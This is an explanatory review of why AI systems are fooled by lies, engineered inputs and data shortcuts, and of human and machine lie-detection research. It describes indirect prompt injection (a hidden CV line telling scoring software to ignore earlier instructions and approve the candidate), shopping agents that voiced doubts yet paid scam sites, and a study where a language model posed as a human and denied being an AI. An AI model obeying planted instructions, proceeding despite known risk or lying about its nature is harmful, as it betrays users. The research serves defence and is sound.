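# Why AI systems miss deception that people catch, and whether the failures can be fixed

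## What it means for an AI system to be deceived

An AI system is deceived when something false or misleading in its input leads it to a wrong answer or a harmful act. The systems discussed here are built with machine learning, so their behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. They filter email, read X-rays, answer questions and, increasingly, shop and fill in forms for their users. The word "deceived" describes what the system did and does not imply that it believed anything. In some cases nobody set out to fool it.

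A common explanation for these failures is that people read context and machines do not. *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, uses the philosophers' phrase "background of obviousness" for everything people take for granted and never state, and concludes that machines cannot sense or read context.

That explanation overstates how well people detect deception and understates how well models do. People who judge isolated statements do barely better than chance. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites as working copies and asked six recent models whether each was a scam. The models identified 97% of them. Yet when a user's request simply sent them to the same sites to complete a task, they made the fraudulent payment or submitted the fraudulent form in 11% to 35% of cases, depending on the model.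 Together, these results indicate that the models can read at least some context.

### Three situations

Sometimes a person lies to an AI system, and the system has to judge the statement. For example, a customer tells a shop's automated refund desk that a parcel never arrived when it did. The wording may not seem odd, since an honest customer could write the same sentence. The courier's record or the customer's history of claims would expose the lie.

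Sometimes a person designs an input to mislead the system itself. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses software to score CVs. An applicant hides a line in their CV that instructs the software to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate. The recruiter may never see the line, and it need not contain a false statement, because it works as a command.

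An AI system can also be misled without a deceiver, by a regularity in its data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image-recognition programs that identified cows well in the usual grassland but failed when the cows were elsewhere, because the programs relied heavily on the grass. In a more serious case, a program that detected pneumonia from X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to tell which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the image, and used that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia to make its predictions.

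Real cases can mix these. A fake shop aimed at human buyers is a lie for a shopping program to judge, and if its owner adds hidden text for machines, it is also an engineered input. The distinction is still useful because preventing each kind of error takes different evidence. Catching a plain lie usually requires checking it against something outside the statement. An engineered input often contains traces of how it was made, though its maker can keep trying variants until one works. An accidental regularity can go unnoticed until the data change.

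### How the systems work

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam and not spam. Its developers collect examples labeled with the right category and run them through a network of simple calculating units, joined by connections whose strengths, called weights, can be adjusted. When the output is wrong, the training procedure shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and after many rounds the network gets most of the examples right. The developers don't specify which features the network should look for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives the example of an image model whose early layers might come to detect edges and simple shapes, which later layers combine into patterns such as faces.

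The developers then check the result on a test set of examples they held back from training. Usually the training and test sets come from one collection, split at random, which can hide a fault. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than random guessing once the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned their positions. Shape, position and even the number of white pixels would all have sorted the training pictures correctly, and nothing in the examples showed that the researchers wanted the network to use shape.

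A large language model learns from text in a similar way, except that the correct answers come from the text itself. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage, and its prediction is compared with the actual continuation. Over an immense number of passages, the weights come to reflect a great deal about grammar, facts and how people write, including how they write untrue things. Developers then train the model further by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify. Many recent models also produce intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before the final answer. Researchers can often read these steps, but they may not accurately record what caused the answer.

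A finished model's weights normally stay fixed while someone uses it. Its information about the case at hand is in its context window, the limited stretch of text (and often images) that it can process at once. The window may hold the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and documents fetched by a search step (an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation). A fact that is neither in the window nor reflected in the weights cannot affect the output. The model processes everything in the window as a single sequence of tokens. David C stresses that a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions to follow and data to read, whereas a database program can enforce one.

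An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment service. The software around the model shows it a web page, the model outputs an action such as a click, and the software carries it out and returns the next page, until the task is over. The model's mistakes therefore have direct consequences. Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers* describes a test in which researchers at the security company Guardio told Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to buy an Apple Watch on a fake Walmart site. Comet completed the purchase despite the site's odd logo and wrong web address.

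### Surface patterns, contextual cues and other terms

A surface pattern is a regularity in the input itself, such as a texture, a phrase or a layout, that goes with the right answer without being the reason for it. A contextual cue is information about the situation, the source, the motive or the wider world that bears on whether to believe an input. Wu and colleagues document a fraud from 2026 in which the two conflicted. A sponsored Google result led to a shop that used the name of the supermarket chain ALDI and offered a television on wheels at a cut price. The page had the brand, "Trusted Store" badges and counters showing dwindling stock, as an honest shop might. But the web address was not ALDI's, the badges had no issuer, and the real chain did not sell such a television. A decision rule that relies on the look of the page is a shortcut, meaning a rule that uses surface patterns,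 works on the usual test data and fails when conditions change.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use, as when the pneumonia program met scans from a new hospital. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often very slightly, to make a model get it wrong. In one example from *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US standards agency NIST, image classifiers labelled altered stop signs as speed-limit signs (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Prompt injection is text planted in material that an AI system reads, written so that the model will obey it as an instruction. Security researchers call cases like the line in the CV "indirect" prompt injection, because the attacker has no direct access to the system.

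Truth bias is the tendency of a judge, human or machine, to call statements true whether or not they are. Lie bias is the opposite tendency. The base rate is the share of statements or messages in a setting that are deceptive. If one message in a hundred is a lie, a judge who believes everything is right 99% of the time but catches no lies. In a laboratory where half the statements are lies, the same judge is right 50% of the time.

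The value of suspicion also depends on the base rate of fraud. One of the six models that Wu and colleagues tested identified nearly every scam site when asked directly, but it also wrongly accused 9% of the legitimate ones. If one site in a hundred were fraudulent, that model would flag about 10 frauds and 89 honest sites in every thousand, and nine in ten of its accusations would be wrong. The 9% comes from only about fifty legitimate sites, and the one-in-a-hundred rate is an assumption, but any detector's alarms become less reliable as the thing it detects becomes rarer.

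### Four possible reasons for a failure

A wrong output has at least four possible explanations, and the output alone does not show which apply. More than one can apply to the same failure, and they call for different remedies.

The system may have learned the wrong cue, as the pneumonia program clearly did. To test for this, researchers change the suspected cue and keep everything else the same, as they did when they moved the stars and moons. If the system did learn the wrong cue, fixing the failure probably requires changing its training.

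A system can also be deceived because it never received the relevant information. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a report by the security company Zscaler, describes how 26 language models judged a fake copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, that the company had found. None of the models took the fake for genuine when they were also given the content of the real site. Without that content, two did: GPT-5.4 when it saw the fake among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it saw the fake alone. The test shows that whether a model accepts a fake page can depend on what else it has to compare the page with. But this was a vendor's test of a single website, so it is weak evidence of how often such errors happen.

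Missing information also commonly causes errors when nobody is deceiving anyone. *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding* (2026) classifies the failures of a system that answers questions from retrieved documents, and in 149 of them (74.5%), the search step had never retrieved the evidence. Agents, however, can often look up what they are missing. When Wu and colleagues explicitly allowed two of their models to consult other websites, neither did so in 100 attempts at the tasks. Whether the agents lacked that information or failed to use it is partly a question of classification.

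A system may also have the information in its context window and not use it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, 2024) separated this from the previous explanation by first checking whether the supplied text was enough to answer the question. When the text was sufficient, the stronger models of the time, such as GPT-4o, did well, but smaller ones often still gave a false answer or none. When it was insufficient, the stronger models often answered wrongly rather than abstaining. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) instead compares a model's answers with and without the supplied passage. On SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions, the baseline error rate was 30.5%. For more than half of that (16.4 points), the model gave the same wrong answer with and without the passage. For another 7.1 points, the passage seems to have misled the model, because its answer changed to an incorrect one from the text.

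The scam experiments support the same conclusion, though less firmly. When Wu and colleagues asked their agents directly whether sites were scams, the agents identified 95% of the sites that had deceived them on errands. So the sites showed signs of fraud that the models could interpret. But the two experiments used different instructions, and the researchers caution that the result does not establish whether the agents had recognised the same risks during the errands.

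The last possibility is that the system noticed the problem and acted anyway. "Noticed" here means only that the agent named a concern in its output or chain of thought. Wu and colleagues found that in 220 of the 492 episodes in which a scam succeeded, the agent had mentioned a risk specific to the website before it took the final step. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to the private owner of a rental, which the site's terms said would not count toward the rent, and then sent the money.

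Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, gave agents a fictitious user's personal data and sent them to 91 fake sites. Even with the most careful safety prompt, agents that flagged a site as suspicious still gave up critical data, such as a social security or card number, in 35.9% of sessions. That figure may include agents that noticed too late, which is not quite the same failure. In the example the researchers quote, the agent voiced its suspicion after it had submitted the card details. The count of 220 is better evidence here because it includes only concerns that came before the agent acted.

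### What different kinds of study can answer

No one method can separate all four explanations, and the research on AI and deception uses several.

- Studies of human judges measure how well people tell lies from truth, and how much that depends on what they know about the situation. Without them there is no standard to hold a machine to.
- Lie-detection experiments give a model statements for which the researchers have the ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of whether each one was true. They can show how often the model is right and which way it leans. They rarely show why.
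- Theory addresses why training would favour surface patterns in the first place, and whether any system could be free of such errors. Its conclusions are as good as its assumptions.
- Controlled experiments on image and language models change one feature of the input at a time. This is the best way to find out which cue drives an output, or whether supplied information has any effect on it, at the price of inputs that can be quite artificial.
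- Studies of agents, on live or reconstructed websites, record what a system does when it has a task to finish and the means to do damage. Acting in spite of a noticed problem shows up mainly here. Causes are harder to pin down because so much varies at once.
- Trials of remedies test whether a change to the training, the design or the supplied information lowers the failure rate. A convincing trial also reports the cost in false alarms, and whether the gain survives an attacker who knows about the defence.

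## How well people spot deception, and what context adds

People are poor judges of whether a stranger is lying. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 reports with 24,483 judges and found that the average judge was right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges recognised 61.3% of the true statements but only 47.6% of the lies.

Those figures come from a specific kind of task. In a typical experiment, about 40 people each judged 16 statements, each 52 seconds long and from a different speaker. The judges usually both saw and heard the speaker. Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which the judges knew the speakers, had received training or could use an aid such as a polygraph. In 343 of the 384 groups of judges, exactly half the statements were lies. The 54% therefore measures how well people can tell lies from truths using a stranger's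 words and manner for about a minute, when a researcher has asked them to look for lies, and it is a poor guide to how often a colleague or a salesman fools them.

Accuracy on that task is stable across studies. Group averages ranged from 31% to 73%, but nearly half of the variance came from chance differences in who took part. Bond and DePaulo put the standard deviation of the real variation between studies at about 4.5 percentage points. Financial incentives don't seem to help much. In an experiment from *Why Don't People Lie More?*, students recorded 200 videos about a news event, half of them truthful. Online participants with a financial incentive to guess correctly still did little better than chance.

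### Weak cues and a habit of belief

*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested two common explanations for this: people may look for the wrong signs, or there may be few reliable signs to look for. The communication researcher Timothy Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact, but research on actual liars does not support this belief. Learning the correct signs would probably not help much, though. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of 88 behavioural cues in which liars and truth-tellers overlapped by 96% on the typical cue.

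Judges also tend to believe the statements they hear, and making them more suspicious does not improve their ability to tell lies from truths. In Bond and DePaulo's data, the groups that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more truths (the correlation between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths was −0.53). Studies differed mostly in how suspicious the judges were, and much less in how well they could tell the two apart.

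Levine now considers this lean toward belief useful, though he at first treated it as a defect. In *Truth Default Theory*, he argues that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and that usually the possibility of a lie does not even occur to them. Communication would hardly work otherwise, and since most people are honest most of the time, believing them usually leads to the right conclusion, although an occasional liar goes undetected. The theory goes back to an experiment he published in 1990, in which he and a colleague raised the judges' suspicions and found that they still leaned toward belief.

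Other researchers doubt that belief is a default in this sense. Levine and Street's *Lie–truth judgments* compares Levine's theory with a rival, the adaptive lie detector account. According to Levine, people accept a statement passively and need a trigger before they can conclude that it is a lie. In the rival account, people weigh whatever information they have by how telling it seems, and they reach "true" and "false" by the same process. Standard experiments cannot easily settle the disagreement, because asking participants whether someone is lying gives them a reason to be suspicious. The results show how people judge when asked, but give little evidence of how often they would have considered the possibility of a lie without being asked.

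### Why the share of lies matters

Hee Sun Park and Levine proposed a simple formula for how a judge's overall accuracy depends on the share of lies:

accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

On Bond and DePaulo's averages, people correctly judge 61.3% of truths and 47.6% of lies. If half the statements are lies, as is usual in a laboratory, overall accuracy is 0.613 × 0.5 + 0.476 × 0.5, or about 54%. If only 10% are lies, it is 0.613 × 0.9 + 0.476 × 0.1, or about 60%. Accuracy rises because more of the statements are true and the judge is better at recognizing truths than lies, although the judge's ability to recognize either hasn't changed.

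When a tenth of statements are lies, someone who believes everything would be right 90% of the time, far more often than the average laboratory judge. Given 1,000 statements, 100 of them lies, the judge would catch about 48 lies and wrongly doubt about 348 honest statements, so only one accusation in eight would be right. This assumes that the judge's accuracy on lies and on honest statements stays the same as lies become rarer. People may well become more trusting when most of those around them are honest, which would bring them closer to 90%.

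This supports Levine's claim that trust is a sensible policy for ordinary conversation. It is less reassuring where a single missed lie does great harm, because overall accuracy counts a missed lie that loses someone their pension the same as a needless question.

### Knowing the situation

If a stranger's manner reveals so little, accuracy has to come from elsewhere, and Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, looks to the meaning of what a person says, compared with what the listener already knows. He distinguishes that meaning from cues, which are countable behaviours such as pauses, glances and the number of details, and from demeanour, the general impression of confidence or nervousness that such behaviours create. His example is a research article that reports 36% accuracy in lie detection. Anyone can see that the figure is low, but only a reader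 who knows the field will find it implausible, because it is far below the usual average and few known processes would push people so far below chance.

In 2010, J. Pete Blair, Levine and Allison Shaw tested whether background information helps people spot deception. Judges who had useful context averaged 75% correct, compared with 57% for those who did not. In all but one of the ten studies, only the background information differed between the groups, so the informed judges' higher scores can't be explained by their having seen worse liars. This description of the design comes from the researchers, as quoted in *Research confirms detection of deception substantially better than chance* (2010), a summary by Reid, a firm that trains interrogators.

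Useful background information can be ordinary. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015) describes the difference it makes to know whether a young man in a police interview is a suspect, a witness or a victim, and what the crime was. General familiarity with the topic also seems to help. In a 2001 study that Levine cites there, college students' accuracy rose from near chance to 69% when the interviews concerned issues on their own campus.

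People reached 75% accuracy with facts that researchers had selected for their relevance. Outside the laboratory, a listener has to find the relevant fact among many irrelevant ones, and may have it wrong. The experiments show that people can use a good contextual cue once they have it, but they don't establish whether people would look for one, or how accurate people with context are in general.

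Context can also make a judge too skeptical. O'Connor, Lyon and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond 50%*, studied how adults judge interviews with child witnesses, whom an adult may have coached to lie. Accuracy improved when the judges got the child's free account of the event together with background on what had happened and on possible coaching. But specific details about the coaching produced a lie bias. In a second study, 100 participants watched the full interview with simpler information about coaching. The lie bias disappeared, and accuracy fell slightly but stayed well above chance. Levine says he has never found a lie bias in his own data, so this result is a useful counterexample and a reason for caution about trying to improve judges simply by describing how people might deceive them.

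### Asking questions

Most experiments also don't let judges question the speaker. *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* (Jarrett, 2014) reports an objection from Levine and his colleagues that judges in the usual study passively watch for telltale signs, whereas real interrogators ask strategic questions to draw out the truth. Levine's team predicted that experts who could ask such questions would detect lies well.

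Strategic Use of Evidence, a Swedish interviewing technique, uses background knowledge to test what a suspect says. Masip and Herrero describe it in detail in *New Approaches in Deception Detection II*. Suppose the police have found a man's fingerprints in a murder victim's flat. If they tell him at the start, he can say that he knew the victim and had visited, whether or not he is guilty. The interviewer therefore doesn't mention the fingerprints until the end. A guilty man will probably avoid mentioning the flat, and may deny that he was ever there. An innocent visitor has less reason to hide the visit and is more likely to bring it up himself. The interviewer needs evidence such as the fingerprints, but doesn't have to read the man's face.

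Other interview methods try to make liars' behaviour more revealing. Masip and Herrero report an experiment in which Aldert Vrij and colleagues asked some suspects in a staged theft to tell their story backward, on the theory that this is harder for liars. British police officers who watched the recordings were right 58% of the time, compared with 46% when suspects told their stories in the normal order. A follow-up only partly supported the idea. The 58% is close to the ordinary laboratory average and well below what Blair and his colleagues got by telling judges something about the situation, though the materials are too different for a direct comparison.

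Interviews and video clips both focus on the moment when the lie is told. In 2002, Levine and colleagues instead asked participants to recall a lie they had detected. According to Social Science Space, the experiment was a turning point in Levine's understanding of lie detection. These recollections can include evidence that a one-minute clip cannot, such as a receipt found a week later or a friend who tells a different story. They cannot be used to calculate an accuracy rate, because people cannot recall lies they never noticed. People may also misremember what first made them suspicious, or mention the proof but forget the odd remark that led them to look for it.

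### The case for a single good cue

Verschuere and colleagues dispute the idea that people are poor at detecting deception from the statement alone. They suspected that judges fail because they combine too many weak signs, and that judges would do better using only one fairly good sign. They chose the amount of detail, since people tend to give more of it when describing something that really happened.

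Two of the nine studies, with 338 participants in total, used statements from students who described what they had been doing on campus in the previous 15 minutes. Half of the students had just carried out a staged theft of an exam and were lying about it. Participants who judged honesty in whatever way they liked could not tell the liars from the truth-tellers. Other participants rated only how detailed each statement was, without knowing that any were false. When the researchers sorted the statements by average rating, they classified 50% to 52% correctly using the honesty judgments and 65% to 67% using the detail ratings.

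In a later study, four interviewers questioned 44 people face to face, scored the detail in their answers from 0 to 10, and treated a score of six or more as a sign of truth. They correctly judged 79% of the people overall, 91% of the truthful ones and 67% of the liars. Considering more signs lowered accuracy in the largest of the nine studies, from 66% for judges who used detail alone to 59% for judges who also considered three other signs. The choice of sign also mattered. Participants' ratings of how much speakers looked away were nearly the same for truthful and lying speakers.

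These are good results for such a simple rule, and the larger studies make luck an unlikely explanation. But the amount of detail is a surface pattern, and the rule works only when honest accounts are more detailed than lies. All the liars were told to lie, and they lied about recent events that an honest person could easily describe. Verschuere and colleagues point out that liars with more at stake may add details to sound convincing. Levine, who advises interviewers to ignore cues altogether, says he is an exception to the rule because he has no visual memory and so could not give a visually detailed account of something he had really seen.

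By Park and Levine's formula, if one statement in ten were a lie, the interviewers would be right about 89% of the time, slightly less often than someone who believed everyone (90%). But they would catch two-thirds of the lies, and 45% of their accusations would be correct, compared with roughly 12% for the average laboratory judge. The exact percentages are uncertain because they are based on only 44 interviews, but the comparison suggests why overall accuracy is a bad way to choose a lie detector when lies are rare.

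It remains unclear how the detail rule would compare with judges who know the situation, because the 75% from Blair and his colleagues and the 79% from the face-to-face interviews come from different lies, told by different people. Attending to detail may be the best approach for a judge who has only the statement, but a record to check it against provides evidence that is much harder for a liar to fake.

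### When nobody mentions lying

In the experiments described so far, all the participants were judging something, even if some did not know that it had to do with lies. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) came closer to a real deception in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a study of romance-baiting scams, in which criminals spend weeks winning a person's trust by text message before steering them into a fake investment. The 22 participants thought the research was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, they chatted on WhatsApp with two partners they believed were people, but one was a language model with a false life story and instructions to deny being an AI.

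The software around the model broke long replies into short messages, added small typing errors and delayed its answers. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46% of the participants (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also reported significantly more trust in the model than in the human partners.

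The comparison between the two partners is the weakest part of the experiment, and it doesn't establish that chatbots are two and a half times as persuasive as professional scammers. The model recommended a productivity app and the humans recommended a puzzle app, so some of the gap may reflect which app people wanted. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, whereas professional scammers have months of practice. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone money.

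The study is better evidence of how suspicion fades. Some participants did wonder about their partner, usually because it seemed to know so much. One asked her partner whether he was using AI to write his answers, because they were so kind. He said he was typing between work projects, and she believed him. When the model forgot a participant's name or introduced itself a second time, an apology for being forgetful was enough to settle any doubts. In Levine's terms, participants met triggers for suspicion, but an ordinary excuse returned them to their default of believing what they were told.

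After the week, the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI and asked which. Twenty of the 22 participants chose correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight, since people who know there is an answer reinterpret small oddities as clear signs. The question was also much easier than the one they had faced during the week, because they now knew that exactly one partner was a machine and could compare the two. Even so, they answered it from conversations they had already had. The agents that Wu and colleagues sent to scam websites showed a similar gap between what they did on errands and what they answered when asked directly.

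## Experiments that use AI as a lie detector

To use AI as a lie detector, researchers commonly either train a classifier on labelled examples of lies and truths or show a general language model a statement and ask whether the speaker is lying. In most experiments of either kind, the AI system, like human judges in a laboratory, has little to go on besides a stranger's statement.

To train a classifier, researchers collect written or transcribed statements that they know, or think they know, to be true or false. Software converts each statement into a list of numbers. In simple systems these are counts, such as how often the speaker says "I" or names a place. Later systems use embeddings, in which a neural network assigns similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. Training then looks for the combination of numbers that best separates lies from truths. A general language model doesn't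 need this training. Researchers give it the statement and a question, sometimes with a few labelled examples, and read its answer.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches on three datasets that many of these studies use: 121 video clips from real trials; 320 videos of people describing someone they like or dislike, half of them lying; and 1,600 hotel reviews, half of them fake. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model far smaller than today's chatbots, on each dataset. They gave GPT-4o the transcripts or reviews and at most ten labelled examples. GPT-4o was more accurate on the trials (79.6% to RoBERTa's 76.3%), but RoBERTa was more accurate on the descriptions of people (67.9% to 55.7%) and the reviews (88.1% to 74.5%).

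The creators of the trial collection labelled statements as deceptive if the verdict was guilty, so a detector scores well by agreeing with the court, even where the court was wrong. A network given only the video, without the words, reached 82% on the trials but 54% on the descriptions of people. With so few trial clips, it may have learned features of the particular speakers or courtrooms. Miah and colleagues warn that it is often unclear whether such systems pick up signs of lying or statistical shortcuts.

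### Twenty-five years of trained classifiers

The largest review of the first approach is by Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*. They found 289 reports on detecting lies from text and pooled the results of 3,653 classifiers. The average accuracy was 74.4% when half the statements were lies (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%).

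That is higher than people's 54%, but it would still produce many false accusations. If a classifier is right about 74.4% of lies and 74.4% of truths, and one statement in ten is a lie, only about 24% of its accusations would be correct. In the review, when 90% of the statements belonged to one category, the predicted accuracy was 83.6%, which is lower than the 90% achieved by always guessing the larger category. According to *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), researchers often consider even 70% too low for sensitive, real-life settings.

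More complex models brought little improvement. Embeddings were 1.5 percentage points better than simple counts of words and other features. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, were 3.5 points better than traditional statistical methods, mostly after researchers had trained them further on examples of lies. Large language models were 1.2 points worse than the traditional methods, but researchers mostly used them without further training. That last comparison included only 12 reports, and Loconte and colleagues stopped searching the literature in March 2025, so it is weak evidence about 2026 models.

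How researchers knew what was true mattered more. Only 36 of the 289 reports (12.46%) had fully verifiable ground truth, for instance because participants described a video that the researchers also had. In another 110, researchers told participants to lie or be honest but had little control over what they then wrote. In 75 reports, the researchers inferred the truth from something else, such as a verdict or the opinion of hired annotators. If the labels come from annotators, a classifier can score well by imitating their guesses, so a high score doesn't show that it detects lies better than people do.

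Only 23.96% of the classifiers were tested on data from a different collection than the one they were trained on. Testing on a different collection lowered accuracy by an average of 4.7 points. Some drops were much larger. Loconte and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier that could detect deceptive opinions did no better than chance on deceptive intentions.

The hotel reviews, which about a quarter of all the reports used, show why a classifier might not transfer. The honest reviews came from TripAdvisor, while researchers paid workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk website to write the fake ones. A classifier can therefore separate the two groups by any difference between hotel guests and paid writers, even one unrelated to lying. The pneumonia program that learned to recognise hospitals had the same problem.

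### Does the 70–75% ceiling belong to the machines?

Loconte and colleagues noticed that their 74.4% was close to the results of quite different methods. People who score statements by hand against a checklist of verbal signs reach about 70%, and interviews designed to make lying mentally harder reach about 71%. They therefore propose that detecting lies from words has a ceiling of 70–75%, which current research practices are unlikely to raise.

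"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading word because the accuracy that has stayed level is an average across many tasks, some much easier than others. One type of network that Miah and colleagues trained on the words alone classified 90% of the hotel reviews correctly but only 66% of the descriptions of people. A new set of tasks could raise or lower the average without any change in the technology.

Lie detection accuracy did not improve much when researchers moved from word counts to neural networks. If the technology were the limit, we would expect that change to have brought large gains. The technology is therefore the least likely explanation for the lack of progress, though researchers have hardly tested the newest models after training them on lies.

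The texts themselves are a more plausible explanation. If an honest person and a liar would write the same sentence, no system can tell from the sentence which of them wrote it. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) tested a situation close to this. They asked people to argue for a given statement and report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if it contradicted the writer's belief, even when the statement was factually correct. For example, someone who believes the sun goes round the earth would count as deceptive if they argued that the earth goes round the sun.

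Classifiers and language models that did well on older datasets performed close to chance on these arguments, in both German and English. The verbal signs that earlier work had linked to lying barely correlated with deception in this data. Judging by the language models' explanations, one reason may be that they often treated factual correctness as evidence of honesty. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the task and that better modelling would not solve it.

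However, the deception in this test may be harder to detect than most real lies. A person who argues for an assigned position, as in a school debate, has less to hide than someone who denies a theft, and doesn't need to invent events. So the result shows that some deception leaves no usable trace in the text, but not how common such deception is.

Research methods can also lower or raise measured accuracy. If a detector were right about 80% of statements but one label in ten were wrong at random, its measured accuracy would be 74%, because it would lose credit for many correct answers and gain credit for only a few wrong ones. Differences between TripAdvisor guests and paid writers, on the other hand, make a detector's task easier and raise its measured accuracy. In the review, Loconte and colleagues found that accuracy was 5.7 points higher when researchers could not verify the statements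 than when they could, and 5.2 points lower when they inferred the labels from plausible evidence such as verdicts.

The 70–75% range therefore seems to reflect both what the texts contain and how researchers built the collections. We can infer little from it about what a machine could do with evidence from outside the statement, because almost none of these classifiers had any.

### Language models that believed nearly everything

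Early chatbots were more likely than people to judge a statement true. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) collected nearly 1,000 judgements from people and chatbots. People were right 50% to 53% of the time and judged 59% to 64% of the statements true, depending on how the researchers phrased the question. The chatbots judged 67% to 99% true. GPT-4 also did not raise the possibility of deception when the researchers didn't ask about it, as Levine's theory predicts of people.

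The wording of the question made a large difference. GPT-3.5 recognised only about 1% of lies when the question was neutral. Telling it that half the statements were lies raised this to 45%, and its overall accuracy rose from 51% to 61%. Outside the laboratory, however, people using a lie detector rarely know what share of the statements are lies.

*Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) reports a repeat of the test with eight newer models and 200 of the hotel reviews, in which results varied widely between models. When the question mentioned that a review might be deceptive, GPT-4.1 still called 93% of them true. OpenAI's o3, which works through intermediate steps before answering, called 49.5% true and was right 74.5% of the time, with about the same accuracy on lies and truths.

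Barkett and colleagues suggest that reasoning steps interrupt a model's tendency to judge text true. Averaged across three companies, models with these steps called 59% of the reviews true, compared with 71% for the others. But with the neutral question, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 called 92.5% of the reviews true, while its V3, which lacks the reasoning steps, called 60% true. So reasoning may help some models, but other differences in how companies train them seem to matter at least as much. The 74.5% figure also comes from the hotel reviews, so it shares their problems. Those reviews have been public for years, and a model may have encountered some of them in training.

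### A model that accused nearly everyone

Language models do not always show truth bias. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 experiments in which gemini-1.5-flash, a small Google model from 2024, judged recordings of people. In one, the speakers were questioned about whether they had cheated in a game. The model recognised 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths, according to *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), an account from Markowitz's university.

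The 85.8% is much less impressive than it sounds, because the model also accused 80.5% of the honest speakers. The difference of about 5 points is smaller than the 9 points for the average human judge in Bond and DePaulo's data. Park and Levine's formula gives its overall accuracy for different shares of lies:

- If half the statements are lies, accuracy is 0.195 × 0.5 + 0.858 × 0.5, or about 53%.
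- If 10% are lies, accuracy is 0.195 × 0.9 + 0.858 × 0.1, or about 26%.

In a group of 1,000 speakers with 100 liars, the model would catch 86 liars and accuse about 725 honest people. Fewer than 11% of its accusations would be correct, compared with 10% if it accused people at random.

When people talked about their friends instead, the same model called 71.7% of them truthful and was right 57.7% of the time, its best result. It may have been reacting to the type of conversation. An interrogation about cheating suggests guilt more than a chat about friends does, but the type of conversation doesn't show which speakers are lying. Telling the model to act as an FBI analyst or a student also changed how often it judged people to be lying, but didn't make it meaningfully more accurate.

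In another experiment, Markowitz and Levine used interviews on which people have scored over 70%. With a realistic share of lies, the model was right 15.9% of the time. *Can AI detect when a person is lying*, a press account by Cohen, attributes the drop to dishonesty being harder to spot. A simpler explanation is that the model accused almost everyone. The accuracy of such a judge roughly equals the share of liars, so it falls as liars become rarer, even if the lies are as easy to spot as before.

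The researchers also gave the model background information. This sometimes made it more suspicious and sometimes more trusting, but Cohen reports that it rarely improved accuracy. People, by contrast, benefited greatly from context in the experiments by Blair and his colleagues. The finding about AI comes from a single, rather weak model, though, and depends on how useful the background was. General information about a situation can change a judge's expectations without helping the judge identify who is lying.

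### Giving models the theories

If language models lack good rules for judging lies, researchers could supply them. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested this with seven theories of deception, inviting the theorists to choose the publications that best represented each one. For every statement, software searched a theory's publications and put the six most relevant passages in the model's context window. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged 700 statements from five collections, with and without the passages, for a total of 39,200 judgements. Levine, whose own theory was among the seven, took no part in building the system or analysing the results.

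The models were right 54.5% of the time with the passages and 54.6% without them. The prompts without passages apparently still contained a summary of each theory's main principles, so the comparison shows that adding the passages didn't help, but not how the models would have done with no theory at all.

The choice of theory had a bigger effect, mainly on how suspicious the models were. With the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details someone could check, they called only 32.2% of statements true. With Levine's truth-default theory, they called 88.1% true. Accuracy varied less, from 50.9% to 58.8% across the seven theories. The most accurate theory was based on details and complications, which fits the finding of Verschuere and colleagues that detail is one of the better signs.

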